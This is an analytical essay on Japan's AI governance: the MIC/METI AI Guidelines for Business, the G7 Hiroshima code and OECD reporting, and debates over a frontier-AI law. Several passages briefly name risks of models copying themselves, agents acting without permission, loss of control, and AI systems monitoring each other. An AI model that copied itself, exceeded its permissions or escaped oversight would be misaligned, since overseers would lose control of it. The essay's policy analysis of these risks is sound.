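The similarities are weak evidence that agile governance came from robot policy. Quality managers have long used a similar cycle, "plan-do-check-act", and the ministries describe the risk-based approach as common among countries with advanced AI. MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026) lists the main texts they compared with their guidelines. These texts come from the OECD, the G7, the EU, UNESCO, Britain's cybersecurity centre, the White House, the American standards institute NIST and the standards body ISO. The list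 does not include METI's robot guidelines, but a comparison with international texts was unlikely to include them.

### Roles and principles

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document" and have revised them three times since publishing version 1.0 on 19 April 2024. *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.01版）* (2024) followed that November, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025) the next March, and the current version, 1.2, on 31 March 2026. Version 1.2 still refers to version 1.10 of a guide to evaluating AI safety, which the Japan AI Safety Institute replaced that July with *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド（第1.20版）* (2026).

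The guidelines define three roles for companies. A developer builds or further trains AI models, a provider puts them into a product or service, and a business user uses that product or service in its work. One company can have several roles. In an example from the appendix, a software company uses another company's service to build an AI agent and sells it to its own customers, which makes the company both a user and a provider. Consumers, patients and others who use AI outside business have no duties under the guidelines, but companies should take them into account.

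Ten principles apply to all three roles. Each company should put seven into practice itself: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. It should work with the rest of society on the other three: education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The ministries add more specific instructions for each role. On safety, for instance, developers should use suitable training data, providers should stay within the developer's intended uses, and business users should follow the provider's instructions.

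The ministries based the list on the Social Principles and foreign texts but changed some of the content. Safety now has its own principle. Innovation was mainly a task for the government in 2019, but companies are now expected to contribute to it. Controllability, which Japan proposed to the G7 in 2016, is back as part of the safety principle, under which companies should ensure that people can control an AI system "as necessary".

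For developers of the most advanced systems, the ministries add the code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process, but they only "encourage" developers to refer to it. Under the code, developers should test a system before release for several dangers, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and the ability of models to copy themselves. The chapter on a related set of Hiroshima principles was for businesses involved with advanced AI in version 1.1, but in version 1.2 it is for all AI actors, as far as each principle is relevant to them.

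### Agents and robots in version 1.2

Much of the new material in version 1.2 concerns AI agents and "physical AI". MIC and METI define an agent as an AI system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal. Physical AI takes in information through sensors, uses an AI model to work out how to reach a goal set by people, and acts without human intervention. Examples in the appendix include an agent that books flights, a self-driving car and robots that find their own way around a warehouse. The definition of physical AI is close to METI's 2006 definition of a robot, so Japanese policy in effect covers next-generation robots again, this time as a kind of AI.

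The appendix lists concrete risks. An agent might order goods nobody wanted or delete files. Agents and robots have more connections to other systems, which gives attackers more ways in. Complicated machines are harder to repair, and their cameras and microphones may record bystanders.

According to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026), the ministries added two main remedies: keeping human judgment in the process and giving a system only the permissions it needs. For example, an agent that arranges meetings needs access to a calendar but not to the company's bank account.

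In a footnote to the appendix, MIC and METI concede that human monitoring alone may well be too slow for rapid exchanges between AI systems, and they suggest studying ways for AI systems to monitor each other. In 2017, MIC's panel had already raised the possibility of using trustworthy AI as a monitor. But someone must first establish that the monitoring system is trustworthy, and the ministries do not explain how a company could do that.

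### A hospital supplier and a foreign model

Suppose a Japanese company builds software on an American company's general-purpose model and supplies it to hospitals. The software analyses endoscope video and highlights areas that may be cancerous. The American company is the developer, the supplier is the provider and the hospital is the business user. If the supplier trains the model further on endoscope images, it also becomes a developer. The appendix includes a similar product that one company both develops and provides.

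In its first analysis, the supplier would consider missed tumours, patients who differ from those in the training data, and doctors who trust the highlighting too much. It might set the goal that a doctor always makes the diagnosis. It would then need a procedure for comparing the software's results with later biopsies, and someone with the authority to withdraw the product. When the American company updates its model, the supplier has to analyse the risks again.

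Along the way it collects and writes a number of documents:

- From the developer, it needs the range of safe uses, the foreseeable risks, the policy on training data and the reasons for each update.
- For its own files, it describes the system's architecture and how it processes data. It also keeps logs and names a person responsible for accountability.
- For the hospital, it prepares a service agreement, a privacy policy and instructions on proper and improper use. It also reports failures, incidents and updates.

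The supplier depends on the American company for some of the most important information. Under the guidelines, developers should document their data and algorithms, as far as possible in a form that third parties can check, but they do not have to disclose all of this documentation. The supplier can ask for more, but a small customer may have little influence over a large foreign developer.

The guidelines leave most of the checking to the supplier. The ministries provide a checklist and a worksheet, and companies may skip worksheet items they do not need. The ministries also advise companies to consider outside opinions, and a company in one of their fictional examples regularly meets outside experts. But the supplier does not have to file anything with either ministry, and no inspector visits. It could pay a private body to certify it under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing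 AI. The hospital is the outsider most likely to ask for the documents, if it has staff who understand them.

Software that helps diagnose disease can count as a medical device under Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act, and the supplier would then generally need approval or certification before selling it. That requirement, rather than the AI guidelines, would probably be the most demanding outside check on the product.

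### Binding law around the guidelines

Privacy law applies to the same product. Gujima (2025) explains in *Overview Of Japan's AI Governance* that companies must specify why they use personal information, and may break the law if their AI processes it for anything else. Before sending data abroad, they need the person's consent or another lawful arrangement. The hospital and its supplier would therefore need one of these before sending identifiable patient records to a server in America. The rules may change, since the Personal Information Protection Commission has been considering how consent should work when companies use data only for purposes such as statistics, including AI development, and published a reform policy in January 2026.

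Other existing laws cover other uses of AI. Gujima writes that a company may violate the law on misleading representations if it publishes a false AI-written product description without checking it. Copyright law applies if an AI's output is too similar to an earlier work and derives from it.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists the Road Traffic Act and the Road Transport Vehicle Act among the laws relevant to self-driving cars. A working group at Japan's Digital Agency has proposed collecting driving data on near misses as well as accidents and sharing it among those involved. This would go further than the injury log in METI's 2007 draft for robots, because engineers could learn from a dangerous situation before anyone was hurt.

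Companies can make the guidelines binding on each other through contracts. If a hospital's contract requires its AI supplier to report every incident within two days, the hospital can sue over a late report, even though the guidelines set no such deadline. The ministries distinguish contracts for using a general-purpose service, for customising a model and for developing a new one, each with different points to negotiate. A company buying a standard chatbot usually has to accept the seller's terms, while one commissioning a new model has more chance to negotiate over testing and liability.

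Public money can have a similar effect, as it does for farmers who buy smart equipment with a subsidy. In May 2025 the government adopted a guideline, based partly on the AI Guidelines for Business, on how its offices should buy and use generative AI. The guideline is addressed to officials, but a company that wants to sell to a ministry will have to satisfy those officials. Baker McKenzie warns that companies that ignore soft law may lose partnerships and market opportunities.

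The guidelines could also matter in a negligence case. If the software misses a tumour and the patient sues, a judge would have to decide how much care a reasonable supplier should have taken, and could consult the guidelines without being bound by them. A supplier with records of following them might then have the kind of "safe harbour" that Kozuka saw in MIC's 2017 guidelines. But the records could also help the patient, for example if a worksheet names a risk and lists no countermeasures. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to write down less.

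A government study group has drafted a guide to how existing civil liability law applies to AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute says the guide is meant to make the outcome of disputes more predictable. This would help both suppliers and patients, but a guide cannot determine how a judge will rule on a particular accident.

### How many companies follow the guidelines

There seems to be no public survey of how many companies follow the guidelines. Such a survey would be hard to design because companies can adapt the goals and choose their own methods. A company that had only published an AI policy and a company that had tested every product could both truthfully answer "yes".

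The appendix presents ten companies and the city of Kobe as examples of AI governance. The companies include NEC, Toshiba, Panasonic, Fujitsu, SoftBank, IBM and Amazon Web Services. These cases show that some organisations have put the ideas into practice, but they are weak evidence of how common this is, because the ministries chose them. Most are large organisations with lawyers and compliance staff. A small company would have to work through a main text of about 40 pages and an appendix several times as long.

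In December 2025, the secretariat of MIC's AI governance panel put companies' difficulties in using the guidelines on the agenda for version 1.2, along with ways to promote them. The law firm Oh-Ebashi LPC & Partners (2026) describes a draft user's guide and a chatbot that should make version 1.2 easier to apply. These tools could help companies that want to comply but find the text too long, though they will do little about companies that don't want to.

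### The review of the list of risks

The appendix gives more than 20 examples of AI risks, from false answers and leaks of confidential information to unemployment and energy use. The ministries divide them into technical risks, which come mainly from AI systems, and existing societal risks that AI may make worse. They stress that the list is incomplete and that a risk is not in itself a reason to avoid AI. They also warn that refusing to use AI until there is no risk would itself be risky.

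The list suits an ordinary business better than a developer of frontier models. It has no separate heading for weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. The ministries cover weapons through the Hiroshima code, and mention in a footnote to the appendix that connected agents could become uncontrollable. In material for MIC's panel, the latest additions on agents and robots were also criticised as basic and poorly organised, because officials had attached them to older text on conventional and generative AI.

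In August 2026 the ministries set up a working group to revise the list. Its nine members include people from SoftBank, Rakuten, the insurer Tokio Marine and the robot company ugo. The chair, Hiroshi Nakagawa, is an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo who previously served on the Robotics Society's committee on law and ethics. His service there is a modest personal link between robots and the AI guidelines, but he also worked on AI policy, and nothing indicates that he brought a particular idea from that committee.

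The group met on 31 August, 28 September and 26 October. It moved from a draft list of risks to a plan for classifying them and a draft statement of basic ideas. The ministries also plan to specify what developers, providers and users should each do about agents, including limiting the agents' permissions and stopping them when they behave abnormally.

日本時事新聞 criticised the secretariat for not publishing its working papers from any of the three meetings. The minutes record that members held a discussion but not what anyone said. Under the group's rules, meetings and papers are public in principle, although the chair or whoever submits a paper can ask for an exception. The news site argued that exceptions had become routine, and called on the secretariat to explain why and to publish at least an outline of the list and the classification.

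The secretariat gave no reason for the secrecy on the page where it posts the group's documents. Officials may have had good reasons, since early drafts can mislead readers and members may speak more freely in private. But the secrecy is hard to reconcile with the ministries' claim that many parts of society help write the guidelines, and it delays companies, which will use the new list to check their own AI. The ministries plan to publish the next version in late March 2027.

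## The G7 Hiroshima Process, 2023 to 2026

The section on the most advanced AI in MIC and METI's guidelines comes from a code of conduct that Japan negotiated with the rest of the G7. The G7 leaders started these negotiations, known as the Hiroshima AI Process, at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. On 30 October they announced eleven guiding principles and the voluntary code for AI developers, according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). Their digital ministers endorsed the full package on 1 December.

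In 2016, the other G7 ministers agreed only to keep discussing Japan's eight AI principles. By 2023 the public was worried about AI, and the G7 members adopted a text under Japan's presidency.

### What Japan, the United States and the EU wanted

Japan mainly wanted interoperability, meaning national rules similar enough that a company can meet them all with much the same tests and documents. CSIS explains that Japan did not expect to set standards through market power, as the United States could, or to lead global standardisation like the EU. It therefore sought agreement on core principles and left both free to write their own rules. CSIS concludes that Japan's AI strategy is aimed more at interoperability than at reducing AI risks at home.

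The United States already had a voluntary scheme. In July 2023 the White House announced commitments on safety, security and trust from seven AI companies. One of them, Inflection AI, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that it supported the G7 code because the code built on these commitments and would make them work "not just in the US but globally". President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI the day the G7 announced the code, according to VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*.

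The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, a binding law with fines, and did not want a voluntary code to replace it. That October, Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, described the code as a bridge until regulation was in place. In the final text, the G7 call on developers to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and accept that each jurisdiction may implement it differently.

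All three could support the code because none of them had to change its laws. The price was a text with few firm requirements.

### What developers should do under the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has the same eleven headings as the guiding principles but explains them in more detail. Any organisation that develops advanced AI can endorse the code, including a university or public body.

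Under the first action, developers should test for risks at every stage, particularly before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it could do harm. The tests should take place in secure environments, and developers should record their data, processes and decisions so that others can trace what happened.

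The G7 listed seven kinds of risk for these tests:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety, for instance if AI controls physical systems or interferes with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of the law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
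- a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or community

Developers need to consider these risks only "as appropriate", and the code doesn't specify any test result that should stop a release. Its preamble contains a general rule against developing or deploying systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but each developer decides what counts as substantial. METI's robot guidelines also left that judgment to the manufacturer.

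Two actions deal with incidents. After release, developers should watch for misuse and new weaknesses, keep records of reported incidents, and consider paying outsiders who find flaws. They should also share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with other developers, governments and the public. But the G7 did not define an incident, set a deadline or choose an authority to receive the reports, so a developer could comply by telling a trade association about a serious problem some months after discovering it.

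The part on security is more specific. Developers should protect a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. They should store the weights in a secure environment, restrict access and run a programme to detect threats from their own staff.

Under the action on research, organisations "commit to" studying safety, security and trustworthiness and to investing in tools that reduce risk. The G7 did not suggest how much they should spend. A company could therefore count almost any safety research towards this action, including work it needed anyway to sell a reliable product.

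### An American text with older relatives in Japan

Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* traces the code to existing policies across the G7. The table compares the code's actions with the main Japanese texts and the White House commitments of July 2023.

| Hiroshima code | Earlier Japanese texts | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test before release | Test in a closed space (MIC, 2017) | Internal and external red-teaming |
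| 2. Find weaknesses and misuse after release | Log of injuries caused by robots (METI draft, 2007) | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws |
| 3. Publish capabilities and limits | Transparency and accountability (MIC, 2016) | Publish capabilities, limits and suitable uses |
| 4. Share information on incidents | No close match | Share information on risks |
| 5. Set up risk management | METI's governance guidelines (2022) | No separate commitment |
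| 6. Protect systems and model weights | Security, in general terms (MIC, 2016) | Protect unreleased model weights |
| 7. Help users identify AI-made content | No close match | Watermarks and similar methods |
| 8. Research on risk | No close match | Research on risks to society |
| 9. Work on the world's greatest challenges | AI for social problems (Social Principles, 2019) | Work on society's greatest challenges |
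| 10. Develop international standards | Collaboration (MIC, 2017) | Part of information sharing |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | Privacy (MIC, 2016) | Privacy, as a subject for research |

The G7 code covers many of the same subjects as Japanese texts, but its wording is often American. Much of its list of dangers repeats the White House list almost word for word, including the reminder that cyber capabilities can also be useful for defence. The G7 added several items, including nuclear weapons, threats to democratic values and the risk that one event could set off a chain reaction. The code's actions on model weights and on rewards for finding flaws also follow the American text closely.

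Japan's robot guidelines had no visible influence on the Hiroshima Process. The G7 refer to robots only indirectly, in a warning that AI might control physical systems, and the White House had already used that phrase. The injury log in METI's 2007 draft loosely resembles incident reporting, but aviation and medicine had similar systems long before.

Shared wording is therefore much better evidence of American influence on the Hiroshima code than of influence from Japan's earlier work on robot ethics. Japan contributed by bringing the governments together and then keeping the process going.

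### How the reporting framework works

A voluntary code is hard to assess unless companies explain what they have done to follow it. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring the code's use, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that year with 20 organisations in 10 countries and launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Leading AI developers advised on the framework, according to Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), so some of the companies answering the questions had helped to shape them.

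The questionnaire has seven sections, which MIC explains in a guide for Japanese companies:

1. How the organisation identifies and evaluates risks.
2. How it manages them and protects its information.
3. What it publishes about its advanced AI systems.
4. How it governs itself and handles incidents.
5. How it helps people recognise AI-made content.
6. What research it does on safety and on risks to society.
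7. What it does to advance human and global interests.

Most questions in the first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had free-text answers. The first question was how the organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Other questions needed only a tick, so a company that used incident reports to identify risks could answer "yes" without mentioning any incidents.

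The OECD publishes each report in full online, under the name of the organisation that submitted it. The OECD says its staff do not review, screen or verify the content beforehand, though its analysts later summarise a round of answers. Organisations that file a report are listed, but the OECD stresses that being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

Nothing in the framework penalises a poor report. A developer could answer every question with a vague sentence and appear in the same list as one that had described its tests in detail. A developer that files nothing does not appear in the list, and only readers who already know the industry will notice. A false answer might still lead to legal action under other laws, such as those on misleading advertising, but only if someone discovered that it was false.

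### Who has filed a report

The OECD published 19 reports in April 2025, and the first round had reached 25 by the end of the year. The OECD then revised the questionnaire and published 31 reports under version 2.0 on 2 October 2026. It published four more in November.

| Country of the organisation | First round, 2025 | Second round, to late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
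| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Other countries | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The net increase equals the number of French reports. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris, so the growth may be due more to a campaign by the French government than to rising demand for such reports. No organisation listed under Britain or Italy, two other G7 members, has filed a report in either round.

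Only 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in the first round had filed again by late November. Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks had not, although all three had pledged to use the new version. More than 50 organisations made that pledge at the launch in May, according to the OECD (2026), but fewer than half of them were on the list six months later. The rest can still file, because the OECD accepts reports at any time.

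The organisations on the list vary widely. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea have all filed in both rounds, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro, joined in 2026. Version 2.0 has separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI, so a transport company no longer has to answer questions about training a frontier model. This should make the reports more relevant. The OECD particularly wants more small businesses to take part.

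For severe risks, however, which developers report matters more than how many do. Meta, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Chinese developers have not filed reports. The French developer Mistral AI pledged to report but had not done so by late November. More reports from small software companies would not show how these developers test their models.

### One answer that outsiders can check and one they cannot

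OpenAI's answer about testing in its first report, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), includes details that outsiders could try to check. The company wrote that "before launching GPT-4o we worked with more than 100 external red teamers". It said they spoke 45 languages, came from 29 countries and had access to the model, one of those behind ChatGPT, for several months. A journalist or researcher could look for these testers and ask what they did. The report also refers to tests of another model by two outside groups, METR and Apollo, and readers can ask them about their findings.

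OpenAI also said that it runs some tests in restricted environments, which "are secured according to our internal standards". It mentioned access limits, logs and monitoring, but outsiders cannot tell how strict the standards are or whether staff follow them. OpenAI has a good reason not to publish every detail, since attackers could use the information. A government inspector or a hired auditor could check such a claim in confidence, but the framework provides for neither.

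Even the first answer, which gives the number of testers, omits the most important information, namely how many serious problems they found and how many OpenAI left unsolved at release. In another answer, the company listed the frequency of flagged outputs and differences in performance between groups of people among its measures of risk, but it gave no figures and referred readers to its research page. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also begins its first answer by referring readers elsewhere, with the words "Please see".

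For general risks, OpenAI estimates how likely each risk is and how much harm it could do, then classifies it as acceptable, in need of reduction, or unacceptable, in which case a redesign may be required. This is close to the method METI recommended to robot makers in 2007. But OpenAI attributes its method to an international standard on information security and to the American institute NIST, so the resemblance does not suggest Japanese influence.

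### What companies left out

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. Organisations developing the most capable models said they had set capability thresholds at which they would add safeguards. Under OpenAI's rules, for instance, a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before the company develops it further. Larger technology companies generally had more advanced ways of evaluating risk and paid more attention to harm across society.

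The analysis also found gaps, summarised in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or similar tools that let others check where content came from. Many worked with universities and governments, but fewer worked with civil society groups. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* describes disclosure about training data as inconsistent, particularly among companies that supply other businesses.

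The reports were also hard to compare, because the OECD let very different organisations answer broad questions in their own words. A more serious problem than inconsistent formats is that readers cannot easily tell what an organisation has done from what it intends to do. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a research site at a Mexican university, recommends more transparency about auditing to make this distinction clear.

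Version 2.0 replaces much of the free text with set choices. That will make answers easier to count, but it may make weak practices harder to detect, since two companies can tick the same box for very different tests. It also makes the two rounds harder to compare. If more companies select "external testing" than described it in 2025, the new form may be the reason. The OECD plans a new analysis of the reports it received by 1 September 2026.

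Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that a company that admitted weaknesses could fall below one that hid them. This concern is reasonable as long as nobody verifies the answers. But without rankings or checks, customers have little basis for rewarding the more careful company, so reputational pressure, on which voluntary rules in Japan have usually relied, remains weak.

Some organisations said that writing the report helped them clarify who was responsible for what and got engineers, lawyers and executives to talk to each other. This is the best published evidence that the framework changed anything inside companies, but it is self-reported and concerns coordination rather than the safety of a model.

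The OECD goes further in its summary, stating that "transparency is becoming a norm, not an exception". Reports from twenty volunteers cannot support that conclusion. The volunteers were probably more open than most to begin with, and their reports cannot show a trend because they describe practices at a single moment.

### Seventy friends and eleven countries

Japan set up the Friends Group of the Hiroshima Process in May 2024 for governments that support the spirit of the process. Membership is voluntary. The group had 62 members in February 2026, after the Philippines, Senegal and Peru joined, according to the secretariat of MIC's AI governance panel. By August it had 69 countries and the EU. A separate Partners' Community of companies and other organisations grew from 36 members to 52 between February and October.

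At a meeting in Tokyo in March 2026, the group prepared an action plan for the following year, which MIC outlines in *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* ("Outline of the Friends Group Action Plan 2026"). The plan consists largely of workshops, seminars and websites. For example, the OECD, MIC and Thailand's foreign ministry planned a workshop on the reporting framework. The most useful item for Japan's original aim is a study of how well the framework fits with national frameworks. MIC is conducting the study with Singapore's media and technology authority and Fayston Preparatory School.

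Membership is good evidence that Japan's diplomacy works but not that anyone has changed their behaviour, because a government can join without passing a law and its companies don't have to report. Organisations from only 11 countries have filed reports across the two rounds. Membership still gives smaller countries some contact with discussions that the G7 would otherwise hold without them, which may matter more to them than the code.

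References in national guidance are a stronger sign. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business refer to the Hiroshima Process, and Canada's government has a toolkit to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI on the basis of the Process. MIC's guide for Japanese companies has a section on it. But Japan and Canada both belong to the G7, and the guidelines and the toolkit are guidance rather than law. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* suggests that Japan's government could use the reports when it investigates advanced models.

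ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, published a guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024. The guide shows that other Asian countries took an approach similar to Japan's, but not that Japan was their model. It is voluntary and written for companies, and several ASEAN members belong to the Friends Group. However, ASEAN ministers had agreed to develop it in February 2023, three months before the Hiroshima summit, and it draws heavily on an earlier framework from Singapore.

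Any effect on contracts would be hard for outsiders to see. The OECD found that companies selling to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts, and that some used their Hiroshima reports to reassure clients. A bank could well ask an AI supplier for its report or require it to follow the code, but the two would rarely publish such a clause.

### Overlap with the EU's code of practice

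The closest foreign counterpart to the Hiroshima code is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet legal duties under the AI Act, and the Commission can fine those that breach these duties.

The two codes share much of their content. Under the European chapter on safety and security, developers of the most capable models test whether those models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and check for offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control. They also bring in outside evaluators, protect the model weights and report serious incidents. Under the AI Act, officials must take account of international approaches when they encourage such codes, and the Hiroshima code was an obvious one. But the drafters could also draw on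 the White House commitments and developers' own safety policies, so the overlap alone does not prove that the Hiroshima code influenced them.

The European code is far more specific about reporting. Developers send a report on each such model to the Commission's AI Office, and they must send a first report on a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Under the Hiroshima code, a developer chooses what to disclose, when and to whom. CSIS describes a similar difference between European and Japanese law. In the EU, officials can act when a company has not followed a required process, while in Japan enforcement depends on whether harm has occurred. Waiting for harm may be tolerable with a care robot that could injure one patient, but it is much harder to defend with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

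xAI's choices suggest how much the legal backing matters. The company signed the safety and security chapter of the European code but has never filed a Hiroshima report. Meta did neither. One company is not much of a sample, but its choice fits a simple explanation, that developers give priority to the code with legal consequences. The OECD itself warns that taking part in its framework does not amount to compliance with any other.

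### The G7 turns to frontier AI in 2026

By 2025 the governments that had agreed the code had different priorities. Donald Trump's administration had repealed Biden's executive order and aimed for American dominance in AI, while the EU was trying to simplify its rules. But the Hiroshima Process survived. In their declaration of 29 May 2026, the digital ministers, including the American representative, commended the revised reporting framework (G7, 2026). They also planned talks on making methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. The code's vague wording limits its effect but has probably helped it outlast changes of government.

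The summit that June in Evian-les-Bains, France, dealt more directly with who controls AI. The leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). Most governments would find such access more useful than a transparency report, and it depends on the US government and a few American companies rather than on the Hiroshima Process.

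On 20 October the digital ministers met again, online, and France issued a chair's statement on frontier AI. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the statement's first group of risks covers cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second is misuse by malicious people for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The G7's 2023 code mentioned models that copy themselves but did not use the term "loss of control", and the ministers' declaration in May did not mention it either.

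The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. They also saw a need to coordinate the sharing of information about risks and incidents, which the 2023 code had left to developers. They favoured using existing arrangements for this, such as standards organisations, the OECD, the international network of AI evaluation institutes and the Hiroshima reporting framework, rather than creating a new body. Companies' cooperation would remain voluntary.

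One option was a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work, for instance after a sudden and serious development in frontier AI, but the ministers did not decide to set it up. Four groups are currently responsible for this work, two of them in the finance and foreign ministers' tracks. A chair's statement is also weaker than the joint declaration of May, since it gives the presidency's account of a discussion.

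As 春夏冬 points out, this preference for existing bodies benefits Japan because it can bring a framework it already runs instead of competing to lead a new one. Hisayuki Fujii, the communications minister, told the meeting that the Hiroshima Process should respond quickly to new risks. He offered Japan's help with risk assessment and information sharing, and with spreading the G7's values through the Friends Group. But the reporting framework is a slow way to respond to new risks, because organisations update their reports about once a year and a minister dealing with a dangerous model would need the facts within hours.

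Other governments have proposed going further or including more countries. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed a new AI safety organisation with his international counterparts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On 9 November, Canada joined the Paris call, a declaration on AI safety and security. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), its signatories accept a "common responsibility" for building advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available.

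The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Much of this repeats the Hiroshima code, but the G20 includes China, whose developers are not on the OECD's list. Japan also brought the OECD's AI principles to the G20 in 2019. The United States will hold the G7 presidency in 2027, so Japan will have to defend the Hiroshima framework there while Britain offers an alternative in the G20.

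## The AI Promotion Act and the Japan AI Safety Institute, 2024 to early 2026

In February 2024, two months after the G7 completed the Hiroshima package, four lawyers and a law professor working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) drafted a binding law for frontier models. In *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Draft on legal governance for promoting responsible AI"), they warned that Europe, the United States and China were moving towards hard law while Japan still relied mainly on guidelines.

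They described two ways this could hurt Japan. An American developer might voluntarily share information with the Japanese government in normal times. But after an accident, it would deal first with the Western regulators that had legal powers over it, and Japanese officials would learn less, and later. A company from a country outside the Hiroshima Process might offer its model in Japan without telling the government anything about its training data or security.

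### The frontier law that Japan did not pass

Under the draft, the government would designate certain developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt for many uses. It would choose them by the size and purpose of their models. Each designated developer would have to:

- test its AI in high-risk areas, using outsiders as well as its own staff
- share information about risks with other companies and the government
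- invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights
- encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses
- adopt ways of telling users when they are dealing with generative AI
- publish what its AI can and cannot do
- support research on risks to society

The drafters took this list from the White House commitments of July 2023 and printed the two side by side. They left out only the eighth commitment, to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

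Unlike the voluntary American commitments, the Japanese draft included enforcement. Developers would report regularly to the government or to a body such as the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), which the government founded that month. Officials would publish their assessment and could demand corrections. After an incident or a breach of duty, they could require further reports and inspect the developer's premises. Developers that ignored their duties or disobeyed orders would face fines or criminal penalties, though the group had not settled the amounts. It also had not decided how to measure a model's size or whether the law should cover only models used for services in Japan.

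The statute would have stated general duties and left companies or industry bodies to write the detailed standards, an approach called co-regulation. Japan's labour ministry had done something similar for factory robots in 2013, when it let employers replace a fence with a documented risk assessment. The drafters referred to the EU's system of product standards and to a Japanese law on the transparency of digital platforms, but did not mention robots.

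### Why the government chose a lighter law

The government considered the idea at first. In May 2024 its AI Strategy Team published *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* ("On the approach to AI regulation"), which favoured using soft law as much as possible, for the same reasons as the AI Guidelines for Business. For developers of large, high-risk models, however, the team thought Japan should consider supplementing the guidelines with a statute. The statute could set out the basic duties, and a specialist body such as the Japan AISI could work out the details with companies.

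The team recorded arguments for and against regulation. Rules might make people more confident about using AI, but they would also cost companies money and might deter them from offering services. The state could find it hard to enforce rules against foreign developers operating online. The team also worried about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Officials might depend on developers to explain opaque AI models to them.

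That summer the government set up a study group under Yutaka Matsuo to decide whether Japan needed a new law. Its deputy chair was Akiko Murakami, director of the Japan AISI, and its members included two of the February drafters, the lawyer Keiji Tonomura and the professor Naoto Ikegai. The group heard from 15 researchers, companies and other bodies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta.

In their interim report of February 2025, *中間とりまとめ*, the study group and its parent council recommended regulating by law only where Japan could not expect companies to deal with a problem voluntarily, a narrower view than the officials had taken in May. They argued that Japanese companies are so careful to obey the law that a new rule could make them hold back research and services more than the rule required. The law professor Fumio Shimpo had drawn the opposite conclusion, that this same care makes companies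 hold back when rules are unclear. The panel presented its claim as a common view and cited no study for it.

The panel also thought that existing laws covered most of the dangers. It listed 14 kinds of risk, with any statutes that apply to each. For a malfunctioning product, these included the laws on road vehicles, medical devices, workplace safety and product liability, so a care robot that drops a patient would already come under binding law. The panel listed no existing law for the last risk, which was that people might lose control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a human.

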